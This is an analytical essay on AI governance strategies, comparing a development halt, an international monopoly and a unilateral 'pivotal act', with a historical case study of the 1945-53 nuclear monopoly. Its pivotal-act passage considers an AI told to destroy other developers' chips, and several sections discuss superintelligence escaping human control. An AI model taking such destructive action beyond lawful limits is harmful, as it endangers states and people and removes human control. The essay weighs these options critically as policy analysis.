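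A commitment will look robust in any analysis that assumes governments will keep it. In the German results, coal and lignite disappear in almost the same way across the scenarios, mainly because the law requires Germany to stop using them by 2038. Their use revives temporarily around 2035 in only a few scenarios, where gas is expensive and carbon removal is cheap. A halt to AI development would also look robust if analysts left out the scenarios in which the treaty collapses.

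Planners can also divide some large commitments into parts. France built 58 reactors after the first oil crisis, and they are now reaching the end of their planned 40-year lives. In *The second French nuclear bet*, Perrier (2018) used Robust Decision Making to test 27 strategies for which reactors to refurbish, rather than a single choice between keeping the fleet and closing it. The analysis treated nuclear costs, electricity demand and carbon prices as uncertain. A government that refurbishes a few reactors first can learn what the work costs before it decides about the others. Hanemann notes that some standard conclusions about option value change when people can develop land gradually.

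AI planners have less room to act gradually. They can build inspections and institutions in stages, but a halt that covers half of the leading developers may achieve much less than half of what a full halt would. Scher and colleagues estimate, for example, that a pause by the United States alone would gain only months.

### When the analysis backs a decisive move

The worked example and the climate study suggest four conditions under which a robustness analysis gives strong support to a decisive move:

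1. The threshold for an acceptable outcome is high enough that holding back does not reach it.
2. The window for acting is closing, and planners will probably lose the chance before they learn enough to choose better.
3. Delay leads to bad outcomes in most scenarios.
4. If the move turns out to be a mistake, the result is still tolerable.

The first and fourth conditions conflict if planners use the same threshold for both, because a mistaken move will rarely meet a high standard. Planners need a target that holding back would miss and a lower floor that even a mistaken move must meet. With a target of 60 points and a floor of 30, the reversible move in the example satisfies the fourth condition, but the irreversible move does not, because it yields 10 points if it is mistaken.

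Minimax regret can favour a move that fails the fourth condition, as it did in the example. A planner who makes that move is taking a gamble, which may be justified, but should not describe the move as safe in all scenarios.

### A reversible halt

A halt meets the first condition for anyone who, like Scher and colleagues, considers a 10 per cent chance of human extinction intolerable. It does not meet the condition for planners who would be satisfied with moderately better odds than today's, since less drastic measures might provide those.

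There are good reasons to think the window is closing. As training becomes more efficient, inspectors will find it harder to detect dangerous runs, and governments may be too disorganised to use the time they have. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that companies and governments have concentrated on preventing accidents and done little to agree on a joint response. In a crisis they might be discussing the crucial decisions for the first time. The figure of 60 points for waiting depends on somebody being able to act promptly on what they learn, and Mengesha gives reasons to doubt that.

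On the other hand, a halt may not be politically feasible yet. Mengesha reports that many researchers expect costly restrictions to become feasible only after a harmful incident or a near miss. If so, waiting could make a halt more likely, provided the incident is not itself the catastrophe. Mengesha also cites experiments in which groups had to contribute money to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. When the players did not know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed. Uncertainty about where the danger begins is a reason to halt early, but it may also make a halt hard to negotiate.

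The third condition is the most contested. Delay is disastrous if alignment is very hard and superintelligence is near, but it does little harm if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will develop like other technologies. Lamontagne's team found that delay fails across a very wide range of climate sensitivities. Nobody has done a comparable analysis for AI, and a simple count of the scenarios in which delay fails would mostly reflect how many of each kind the analyst chose to include.

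Whether a mistaken halt is tolerable depends on its design. A halt that leaves existing chips running is easier to tolerate than one that scraps them. A halt also needs a procedure for ending it, because officials and companies that benefit from the restrictions may fight to keep them.

### An international monopoly

The case for an international monopoly also needs a high threshold and a closing window, but supporters have more difficulty showing that they must act now. Governments could halt development first and create a joint project later, a possibility that Scher and colleagues leave open. But governments could not go back to a halt once the joint project had built a superintelligence. The argument for halting first is weaker if the halt would soon collapse, or if governments would agree to stop their own companies only in return for a share in the joint project.

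Delay is also bad in fewer scenarios. A monopoly could give researchers the time they need if alignment is achievable but competing companies are too rushed to achieve it. But if alignment is very hard, a joint project that presses ahead may cause the same disaster as a private one.

A mistake is tolerable only until the consortium builds a superintelligence. After that, even if the system is aligned, member states might be unable to remove a small group that had taken control of it. The analysis could support founding the consortium with a strict limit on what it may build. Allowing it to build superintelligence would then be a separate decision that is much harder to justify.

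### A unilateral pivotal act

The strongest argument for a pivotal act is timing. A developer with a powerful AI that it can control may be only months ahead of a competitor with an unsafe one, so it can't wait years for better evidence. Yudkowsky also thinks that delay ends in disaster in nearly every scenario and that no moderate measure offers acceptable odds.

It fails badly on the fourth condition. Suppose a company tells its AI to destroy every other developer's chips. If the company is wrong about having the AI under control, it may cause the catastrophe it was trying to prevent. If it does control the AI but is wrong about the danger from others, it has attacked the infrastructure of nuclear-armed states for nothing. The company also has to decide without the most valuable piece of information, which is whether its own AI is trustworthy.

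A mistake is more likely because anyone can act alone. If five developers reach this point and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that its system is safe enough to use, the chance that at least one makes that mistake is 41 per cent. A treaty reduces this danger because several governments have to be persuaded before anything happens.

Defenders of a pivotal act can correctly reply that a failed attempt makes nothing worse if everyone will die otherwise, so the act has almost no regret in scenarios where every other strategy fails. But a robustness analysis also has to include scenarios in which regulation, a halt or ordinary safety work would have succeeded, and there a mistaken pivotal act could turn a good future into a catastrophe. For the analysis to recommend the act, its defenders would have to show that those scenarios are too implausible to count, and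 their case would then depend on a single world model.

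## The charge that single-endgame bets are fragile

Critics of single-endgame bets think that halts and monopolies share some of the weaknesses of a pivotal act. Their argument has three premises:

1. A single-endgame plan works only if many conditions hold together.
2. Planners will misjudge some of those conditions.
3. A failed plan leaves the world worse placed than a hedge would have done, where a hedge is a spread of measures that don't all depend on the same conditions.

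The critics' argument depends on the third premise as much as on the other two, because a bet that will probably fail may well be worth making if nothing is lost when it does.

### How the odds multiply

Suppose a halt depends on five conditions. The United States and China must agree to it, other countries must join, inspectors must be able to find the chips, training must continue to need large numbers of them, and governments must keep to the treaty until researchers have solved alignment. If each condition independently has an 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. At 70 per cent each, it is about 17 per cent.

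Small errors about each condition compound into a large error about the whole plan. A planner who gives each of five independent conditions a 90 per cent chance will expect the plan to work 59 per cent of the time. If the true figure for each is 80 per cent, the plan's chance of working is 33 per cent, and the planner's estimate is nearly double that.

But the conditions are unlikely to be independent. Governments that trust each other enough to sign a treaty are also more likely to admit inspectors and keep their promises. Suppose the world is equally likely to be cooperative or hostile, and each condition has a 95 per cent chance of holding in a cooperative world and a 65 per cent chance in a hostile one. Each condition still has an 80 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is now 44 per cent. If the five conditions always held or failed together, the plan would work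 80 per cent of the time.

Some conditions are less likely to hold when others do. Governments might agree to a halt only after a frightening incident, and by then training might be cheap enough to hide. In the worst case, no two conditions fail in the same scenario, so every failure ruins a plan that would otherwise have worked. Five conditions that each have a 90 per cent chance of holding would then all hold only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent if they were independent.

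Anyone can make a plan look hopeless by listing more steps. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver named six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him even odds at each and arrived at about 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived three stages is probably stronger than people thought, so the odds at the fourth should go up. Likewise, when planners estimate the chance that smaller countries will join a halt, they should assume that the United States and China have already signed.

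Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust all these figures. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that estimates of AI risk have no sound basis because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. The same objection applies to anyone who gives a treaty's conditions an 80 per cent chance of being met. The arithmetic is a good reason to be less confident in longer plans, but we can't use it to calculate a real plan's odds.

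People who commit to one endgame can reply that their plan may include fallbacks. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's governance researchers favour first building an "Off Switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI) and halting later. If governments refused to halt now, they could still use the switch later.

A fallback helps less if it tends to fail when the main plan does. If everything is independent, a fallback that works half the time raises the overall chance of success from 33 to 66 per cent. Suppose instead that the fallback works 80 per cent of the time in the cooperative world and 20 per cent in the hostile one. The main plan alone then has a higher chance, 44 per cent, but the two together reach only 62 per cent, because when hostility makes the plan fail, the fallback usually fails too. The best fallback for a halt may therefore be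 something that needs no treaty, such as better defences against pandemics, though that would do little against a superintelligence.

Whether a plan with a 44 per cent chance of success is worth choosing depends on the alternative and on how much damage failure does. If success is worth 100 points, failure nothing and a hedge 40, the bet is better than the hedge at 44 per cent but worse at 33. If a failed attempt also does 20 points of damage, the bet is worth only about 33 points even at 44 per cent, and the hedge is better. The third premise therefore matters at least as much as the multiplication.

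### The cost of changing strategy

A failed bet does less damage if planners can still change course. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) examines this and compares three strategies.

- Under Cooperative Development, national and international rules help trustworthy developers stay ahead and use their lead to build defences.
- Under Strategic Advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and races for a dominant position.
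- Under a Global Moratorium, countries jointly slow or stop AI development above a set level.

Martin, Bullock and Katzke graded the difficulty of alignment from 1 to 10. In the easy cases (1 to 3), existing training methods are enough. In the moderate cases (4 to 7), methods that are still experimental would work. In the very hard cases (8 to 10), alignment needs fundamentally new approaches or is impossible. The table shows a simplified version of their preferences by difficulty and by the time left until AI can fully replace a human remote worker.

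| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
| Moderate | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development with strict oversight, or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

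The three researchers made these judgements assuming that all three strategies are feasible and that the planner starts out roughly indifferent between them. On those assumptions, every strategy is the wrong choice in several cells, so a planner who can never switch has to be right about both alignment and timing.

Switching is easiest from Cooperative Development. Governments could gradually tighten their controls until they amounted to a moratorium, or take over their companies and race. Leaving Strategic Advantage is far harder because the race has destroyed much of the trust required for either alternative. A moratorium could give way to cooperation, but if chips had kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance suddenly as soon as governments lifted the limits. The researchers consider a move from a moratorium to Strategic Advantage infeasible.

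This is a good argument for starting with cooperation, but the flexibility is less useful than it seems. It takes time to use, and the researchers rule out cooperation when time is very short because the pressure to race would be too strong. The forecast quoted in *Foundational Beliefs* gives even odds of artificial general intelligence by the end of 2029, which makes the left-hand column about as likely as the other two combined, and cooperation doesn't appear in that column. Martin, Bullock and Katzke also accept that if China does not negotiate in good faith, trying to cooperate will probably use up some of the lead needed for a later race.

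Their comparison also partly supports the third premise. They warn that a failed moratorium may be much worse than none. If it slows the most careful developers but not the reckless ones, the careful ones lose the lead that both other strategies depend on.

### When the danger is smaller than expected

A bet can also go wrong when the plan succeeds but the danger was never real. Governments might negotiate a halt, enforce it perfectly and then find that AI was never going to escape human control. This error most worries Narayanan and Kapoor. They expect AI's worst effects to come from people and organisations using it for their own ends, for example to spy on citizens or drive down wages. Protecting people from such uses means spreading power widely, the opposite of the concentration needed to protect them from a superintelligence.

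For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that policymakers can compromise. A half-strict licensing system, for instance, might be too weak to contain a superintelligence but strong enough to entrench a few large companies. They also argue, on grounds of political legitimacy, that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That makes a halt harder to justify, though someone who believes in the danger could answer that building a superintelligence also imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it.

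They add that central control could help create the systems it is meant to prevent. Developers who don't trust their users may let AI systems make safety decisions on their own, and give those systems access to private data so they can judge whether a request is malicious. This gives the systems more autonomy and power. The warning is fair for safety measures inside AI companies, but it hardly applies to a treaty that stops companies from training more capable systems.

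In a 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe three features that make a government intervention "extraordinary": it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, it burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through emergency powers. An intervention with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

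Critics of single-endgame bets expect government limits on access to dangerous AI to escalate. Rivals can match the most capable AI within months, so a government determined to keep dangerous abilities from most people would have to restrict downloadable models, then online access to capable ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still defeat all of these restrictions, and the damage would be greater if governments had neglected their other defences.

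Their historical example is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory "backdoors" that would let it always read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Encryption later became the foundation of online banking and shopping. Officials had evidently misjudged a technology that turned out to be mainly protective. But the courts and the executive eventually removed the restrictions, so the case also shows a democracy undoing such a mistake.

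Kapoor and Narayanan's case also depends on a world model. Their follow-up deals mainly with misuse, such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases, rather than AI systems that nobody can control. Their claim that rivals are only months behind isn't decisive either, since supporters of a halt can treat it as a reason to make the halt international.

### Rivals who won't wait

A bid for monopoly is also fragile because other states can see it coming. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that races for superintelligence endangers every other state if it loses control of it, and has them at its mercy if it keeps control. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project whether or not they expect it to succeed. They could begin with covert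 cyberattacks that degrade training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centres.

Hendrycks and his co-authors make this charge against proposals for an American "Manhattan Project" that would gather the country's AI chips and best researchers in a desert compound. Satellites could easily find the compound, a missile could destroy it, and many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. The plan works only if China does nothing to stop it, despite facing permanent inferiority or the risk of extinction.

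The engineer Eric Drexler makes a related argument in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. No state can be sure how capable its own systems will be next year, how well they will perform in war or what its rivals have already stolen. This uncertainty makes a race a poor gamble, but Drexler thinks removing it could be worse. A government convinced it was losing might take extreme measures, possibly including a nuclear explosion high above the coast to burn out data centres hundreds of kilometres inland.

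A successful monopoly requires, among other things, that the leader get far ahead and that its rivals hold back. If Drexler is right, the rivals have less reason to hold back the further ahead the leader gets, so treating the two conditions as independent would overstate the plan's chance of success. The objection is much weaker against an international monopoly that includes the main rivals, since they would be attacking their own project.

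Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a voluntary moratorium, because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities that would trigger a pause, and without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. MIRI's treaty is at least designed to meet this objection, through inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a forbidden project.

The critics' alternatives also depend on conditions. Hendrycks and his co-authors call their combination of deterrence, nonproliferation and economic competitiveness "robust", but deterrence requires states to notice a rival's project in time, distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary AI work, and sabotage the project without starting a war. If each step has an independent 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is about half.

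Drexler proposes a "late pivot", in which states go on competing for now and turn to cooperation as the risks and benefits become clearer. This relies on a forecast that AI will deliver four capabilities in order: provably secure software, ways to verify an agreement without exposing secrets, enormous manufacturing capacity, and enough defensive weapons to make everyone safer. The pivot fails if somebody panics before the last of these arrives. Drexler's near-term suggestions, such as joint work on verification and safety standards, depend on far fewer assumptions.

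Hedges therefore rest on assumptions too. Their advantage, when they have one, is that a single false assumption doesn't make every part fail at once. Even that may not help in a scenario nobody listed. If AI systems became dangerous in a way that neither inspectors nor cyber defences were built to detect, a halt and a broad package of measures could both fail. A government that had kept money and experts in reserve would be better placed to respond, but only if the danger developed slowly enough for it to redeploy them.

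### The unilateralist's curse

A harmful bet becomes more likely when any one of several groups can make it for everybody. Suppose five developers could each carry out a pivotal act whose true value is −1, meaning it would do harm. Each developer estimates that value with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, and acts if its estimate is positive. A single developer would wrongly go ahead 16 per cent of the time. If the developers' errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 per cent with five developers and 82 per cent with ten.

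Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Nobody in the example is reckless or biased, but the most optimistic developer decides the outcome, and the most optimistic of several honest estimates is usually too high. If the five developers agreed to act only when at least three were in favour, the chance of a mistake would fall to about 3 per cent.

Shared decisions can also fail in the opposite direction, by blocking a beneficial act. Suppose the act is worth +1 and all five developers must agree to it. If each independently recognises the benefit 84 per cent of the time, they act only 42 per cent of the time. A treaty that any major power can block has the same problem. Developers who read the same research and hire from the same universities will often make the same mistake, so five of them check one another less than the example implies, but they also add less risk than five who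 err independently.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch argues that planning a pivotal act does harm even if nobody ever carries it out. He also observes that successful AI companies don't seem to hold the pivotal-act philosophy. This is weak evidence, since a company that did hold it would have good reason to keep quiet. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposes a change carried out by many institutions instead. He acknowledges that this takes more coordination, but expects it to involve less extreme risks.

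Some defenders reply that a pivotal act need not attack anyone. Developers could use an aligned AI to create fast digital copies of human minds, which would then work out how to build a fully trustworthy superintelligence. This plan avoids the charge of aggression but requires more conditions to hold. The first AI must be aligned, the copying must work quickly, the copies must stay trustworthy, and the developers need enough of a lead to finish before someone else builds an unsafe system.

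Believing that only one plan can work is also dangerous. A card player who is losing can count the cards that would still win the game and play as though one of them will turn up. People planning for AI can't count the ways the world might still be saved, so they may take a terrible risk to pursue the one they happen to have thought of. They can make this mistake just by forgetting to look for alternatives, without ever deciding that none exist.

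### How MIRI changed its bet

MIRI, which now campaigns for a halt, has abandoned several earlier bets. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this was wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to alignment. In 2017 it began a new research programme to find a way of building alignable AI without relying on standard machine learning.

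MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) announced that the programme had "largely failed". Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, explained that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the underlying theory, but he could see that progress was too slow given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive. MIRI, which spent slightly more than $7.4 million that year, had no replacement plan. Some staff left, others tried to rescue the work, and MIRI's leaders considered supporting a more diverse set of research projects.

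MIRI changed its strategy in 2023. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that the organisation had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made policymakers and the public more willing to discuss extinction, which surprised MIRI's leaders. They still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but knew of no plan with better odds. One colleague publicly disagreed and wanted to keep a substantial focus on research.

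MIRI's shift from research to campaigning for a treaty rebuts the charge that a committed organisation can't change course. But its leaders kept most of their world model. Since the early 2000s they have believed that alignment is the central difficulty, and the failure of their own research made them more pessimistic about it. If alignment turns out to be easy, both the research programme and the treaty campaign will have addressed the wrong problem.

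The change also did little harm to others. MIRI spent money and several years on unsuccessful research, but that research did not start an arms race. A government that had spent those years racing for dominance could not have ended its bet with an announcement. MIRI has since tried to stay flexible. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked for donors who would let MIRI pursue a variety of unusual projects, each with a small chance of working. Its main aim has not changed, however, and its newsletter *Announcing* (2026) presents the draft treaty as a demonstration that a global halt is possible.

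### Recognising failure in time

MIRI took about three years to give up on its research programme and roughly another three to settle on a replacement. In December 2019, a year before it declared the programme a failure, it was still reporting "steady progress", though it admitted that the concrete results were disappointing. If advanced AI is as close as many forecasters think, there is not enough time for another six-year cycle.

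Soares compared the speed of the research with the time remaining, rather than waiting for proof that it could never work. Planners can use the same comparison to set a deadline. If the danger may arrive in five years and the best alternative takes three years to build, they have to decide within two years whether to build it, using whatever evidence they have by then.

In an online debate about pivotal acts, one participant suggested seeking agreement first and considering force only if that failed. Another asked how anyone would know it had failed, since by the time they were sure, it would probably be too late. Both halts and monopolies face this difficulty, but some of their conditions are much easier to observe than others.

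Observers can fairly easily see whether the United States and China are negotiating. They can also measure the cost of training, which matters a great deal to a halt. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. Its supporters could therefore name a level of training efficiency at which inspections would no longer catch a dangerous project, and track how fast developers are approaching it.

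Secret projects are much harder to observe. Drexler cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years when it was discovered in 2023. If inspectors find nothing, the halt may be working or a violation may be well hidden. A sensible plan would specify in advance how many surprise inspections, whistleblower reports and intelligence checks inspectors need before they can treat a lack of findings as evidence of compliance.

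Planners can also give up too soon. Arms-control talks often stall for years before they succeed, and an organisation that abandoned its plan at every setback would never finish anything difficult. People who have spent years on a plan are poor judges of whether it is still working, so writing down the warning signs, the deadline and the next step before starting makes them less likely to quit too early or too late. Someone outside the organisation should probably check the plan's progress against what was written.

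The most important condition for a monopoly is that the consortium's first superintelligence is aligned, and no such arrangement covers it. If the system is misaligned, that may become obvious only after it is running, when nobody can switch to another plan. The consortium's members would therefore have to make their last real decision about the bet before building the system.

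## A historical test: the American nuclear monopoly and its aftermath, 1945 to 1953

People who argue about AI endgames often cite the years after 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs and nobody expected that to last. Several proposals from that time closely resemble today's plans for an AI monopoly. Historians can now compare those proposals with declassified records, which makes the period a rough test of both charges.

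### Russell, preventive war and the Baruch Plan

Nine days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the philosopher Bertrand Russell (1945), in *The bomb and civilization*, proposed that one international authority should have the sole power to make atomic bombs. It would control all uranium and have enough troops to protect it. To bring this about, the United States would use its temporary superiority to make other countries disarm or join it in a close military alliance. If this took "one or two wars", Russell expected them to be brief.

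Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, went through Russell's statements from 1945 to 1948 and found that he supported threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control, rather than the unprovoked attack that critics have often accused him of advocating. Until the end of 1947, Russell generally thought that Moscow would give way. He became less sure in early 1948, after the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia. That May he wrote in a private letter that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, yet he still endorsed the threat. Later that year, his public statements put more emphasis on strengthening Western defences.

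Others favoured using force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists the American generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among them. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot suggested an ultimatum, with atomic strikes on Soviet nuclear facilities if Moscow refused. Supporters of preventive war typically assumed that the two powers would fight sooner or later, and that a war would be far worse once both had the bomb. Their plans also depended on the United States having enough bombs and knowing where to drop them.

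The United States officially proposed an international monopoly by consent. In March 1946 a group of experts led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer concluded that inspections alone would not be enough and proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's uranium and run every facility with military uses. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN, known as the Baruch Plan. It barred the Security Council's permanent members from vetoing the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The Soviet Union had to open its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. The plan therefore depended on Stalin accepting foreign inspectors, and on each government trusting the other to complete the later stages.

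### The American arsenal

The United States had 9 nuclear bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, according to figures that the U.S. Department of Energy declassified in 1993. *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* (Gartner) gives an older series of 11, 32 and 110, which would still be a small arsenal for a war against a country the size of the Soviet Union. The government kept the number secret, so Russell could not have checked it when he said in 1947 that a war in the next year or two might be short.

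The bombs were also hard to assemble and deliver, and a lack of intelligence made it immensely difficult to choose targets, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. A strike on Soviet nuclear facilities would probably have started a general war, in which the Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. By their crude estimates, millions of Soviet citizens would have died, along with hundreds of thousands or even millions of people in allied countries. Albert Einstein objected at the time that even a victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and the United States policing the Soviet Union for generations, as Convergence Analysis recounts.

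### The first Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces what American intelligence analysts had predicted.

| Date of estimate | When the analysts expected the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | Probably not before 1953, and almost certainly not before 1951 |
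| 1 July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The last of these estimates came out five days before the test. Its most probable date was nearly four years too late and its earliest date was about ten months too late, so even a planner who had prepared for the earliest date would not have been ready in time.

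The analysts went wrong mainly because they trusted pre-war geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium. They got good evidence to the contrary in early 1947, when they learned that a factory at Bitterfeld, in eastern Germany, was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, had no plausible use except making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of it. But the analysts decided that the Soviet Union could not have enough ore for a programme of that size, and kept their estimate.

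This mistake worked partly against the bold plans. Zaidi and Dafoe think that overconfidence in the American lead dampened enthusiasm for preventive war, because there seemed to be plenty of time. An official who wanted to issue an ultimatum and believed the 1948 estimate might sensibly have waited until 1950, when the United States had 299 bombs, but the monopoly was over by then. Russell's timing was better than the analysts', since the United States remained the only nuclear power for about twenty months after his 1947 warning. But the United States would have had few bombs to back a threat made during the monopoly.

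### Why the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan

In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Documents from his archive, discussed in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that he followed the negotiations closely, but not that he wanted an agreement. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviets, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

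Soviet leaders had understandable reasons to refuse. Inspectors might find targets for American bombers, and openness could weaken the regime. The United States and its allies dominated the UN, so Soviet officials expected them to dominate the new authority too. The order of the stages also favored the United States. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that Baruch was asking to see both before the United States decided whether to continue the game.

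The American government was not fully committed either. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that it had lost hope in international control by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda, as did the Soviet Union. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council left the vote without effect. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the plan, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would have looked dangerous to the other.

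The original version also relied on a technical mistake, the belief that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that countries could run power stations on it but not make weapons from it. This turned out to be impossible, so the monopoly would have had a serious gap even if Stalin had signed.

But the failure of the Baruch Plan did little damage. Neither country slowed its weapons programme during the talks, and the United States could still pursue other policies afterwards. A failed preventive war could have killed millions. The objection that bold bets are fragile therefore applies much more strongly to preventive war than to the Baruch Plan, although both aimed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

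In 1957 governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was much weaker than the authority Baruch had wanted. Signore Galilei's essay *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) applies this history to superintelligence and tentatively concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

### Containment and Project Solarium

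While these plans failed or went untried, the United States settled on containment, which meant using alliances, economic aid and military strength to stop Soviet power from spreading while waiting for the Soviet system to weaken or change. Containment did not require a particular end state, since it could succeed if the Soviet Union collapsed, became less hostile or withdrew its troops from eastern Europe. But it depended on a world model in which deterrence would hold and waiting would favor the West.

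In 1953, President Eisenhower had this policy re-examined in Project Solarium, in which three teams each developed and defended a different strategy. The teams presented their work to the National Security Council on 16 July. The table is based on the declassified summaries in Lay (1953), *Memorandum to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary (Lay)*.

| Team | Strategy | View of time | Expected cost |
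|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keep strong forces, build up allies and exploit Soviet weaknesses without materially raising the risk of general war | Soviet power would decline if the West stayed strong | About $40 billion a year in the long run |
| B | Announce a line around the Soviet bloc, and treat any military advance across it as the start of a general war | A long peace would allow helpful changes within the bloc | No lower than current spending, but more stable |
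| C | Break up the bloc through political, economic, covert and limited military pressure | Time favoured Moscow, which would be able to deal the United States a destructive blow within five years | About $60 billion a year at first, then below $45 billion by 1958 |

Team C came closest to betting on a single endgame, since it wanted to end the cold war by winning it. By 1965 it expected the countries of eastern Europe to be free, or so rebellious that they weakened the Soviet Union. It accepted a greater risk of general war. It also expected America's allies to object, so it proposed telling them the full plan only gradually, as successes came in. Team A replied that if the United States won a war, it would have nothing to replace the Soviet government with. Team B considered starting a preventive war while the American lead was still wide, but rejected the idea.

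In October, the National Security Council (1953) adopted NSC 162/2, a policy that was closest to Team A's. It continued containment but relied heavily on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation, much as Team B had suggested. It allowed political and covert pressure on the Soviet bloc without adopting Team C's programme for breaking up the bloc.

Solarium forced each team to say which side it thought time favoured, and Teams A and C disagreed mainly about this. But it was not a robustness analysis. The summaries record no attempt to score Team A's strategy as if time favoured Moscow, or Team C's as if it favoured the West. Nor did the exercise rule out a preventive strike, which Eisenhower briefly considered after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device that August.

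American leaders rejected the most drastic options, but the strategy they chose, containment, was still large, expensive and dangerous. Team A expected the United States to bear its costs for ten years or more, and was prepared to use military force against Soviet expansion even at grave risk of general war.

### How much survival proves

The two countries never fought a nuclear war, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Team A's view of time proved right, but only after almost four decades. Meanwhile, Britain, France and China built bombs, and the American stockpile grew to 31,255 warheads in 1967. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) reports that 3,748 remained in September 2023, not counting about 2,000 waiting to be dismantled. Convergence Analysis points out that the world still has no lasting security from nuclear war, because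 deterrence works only if leaders behave rationally. Containment never reached an endgame for nuclear risk, which supports the criticism that broad strategies can leave the main danger in place.

Survival is weak evidence that this was a safe choice. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war since 1949 had been 1 per cent a year. The world would still have had a 46 per cent chance of getting through the next 77 years without one. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 93 per cent. Survival is only about twice as likely at the lower risk, so we can't infer from it with much confidence which risk we faced.

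The case for containment is stronger if it rests on the alternatives available in the late 1940s rather than on how the cold war turned out. Preventive war would probably have caused enormous loss of life, and it might only have delayed the Soviet bomb. International control would have been preferable if it had worked, but neither government was willing to accept what it required. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly recommend studying how people in the period formed beliefs and made decisions rather than relying on the outcome, because it is a single case and one large shock could have changed the result.

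### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Some differences make an AI monopoly look even harder to achieve than Baruch's. Governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades, but private companies lead AI development and sell their products throughout the economy, so a ban would cost far more. Zaidi and Dafoe add that states can detect nuclear tests and missile deployments from outside, while AI is harder to verify. Convergence Analysis notes that thieves can copy a trained model, so dangerous AI could spread much faster than bombs did.

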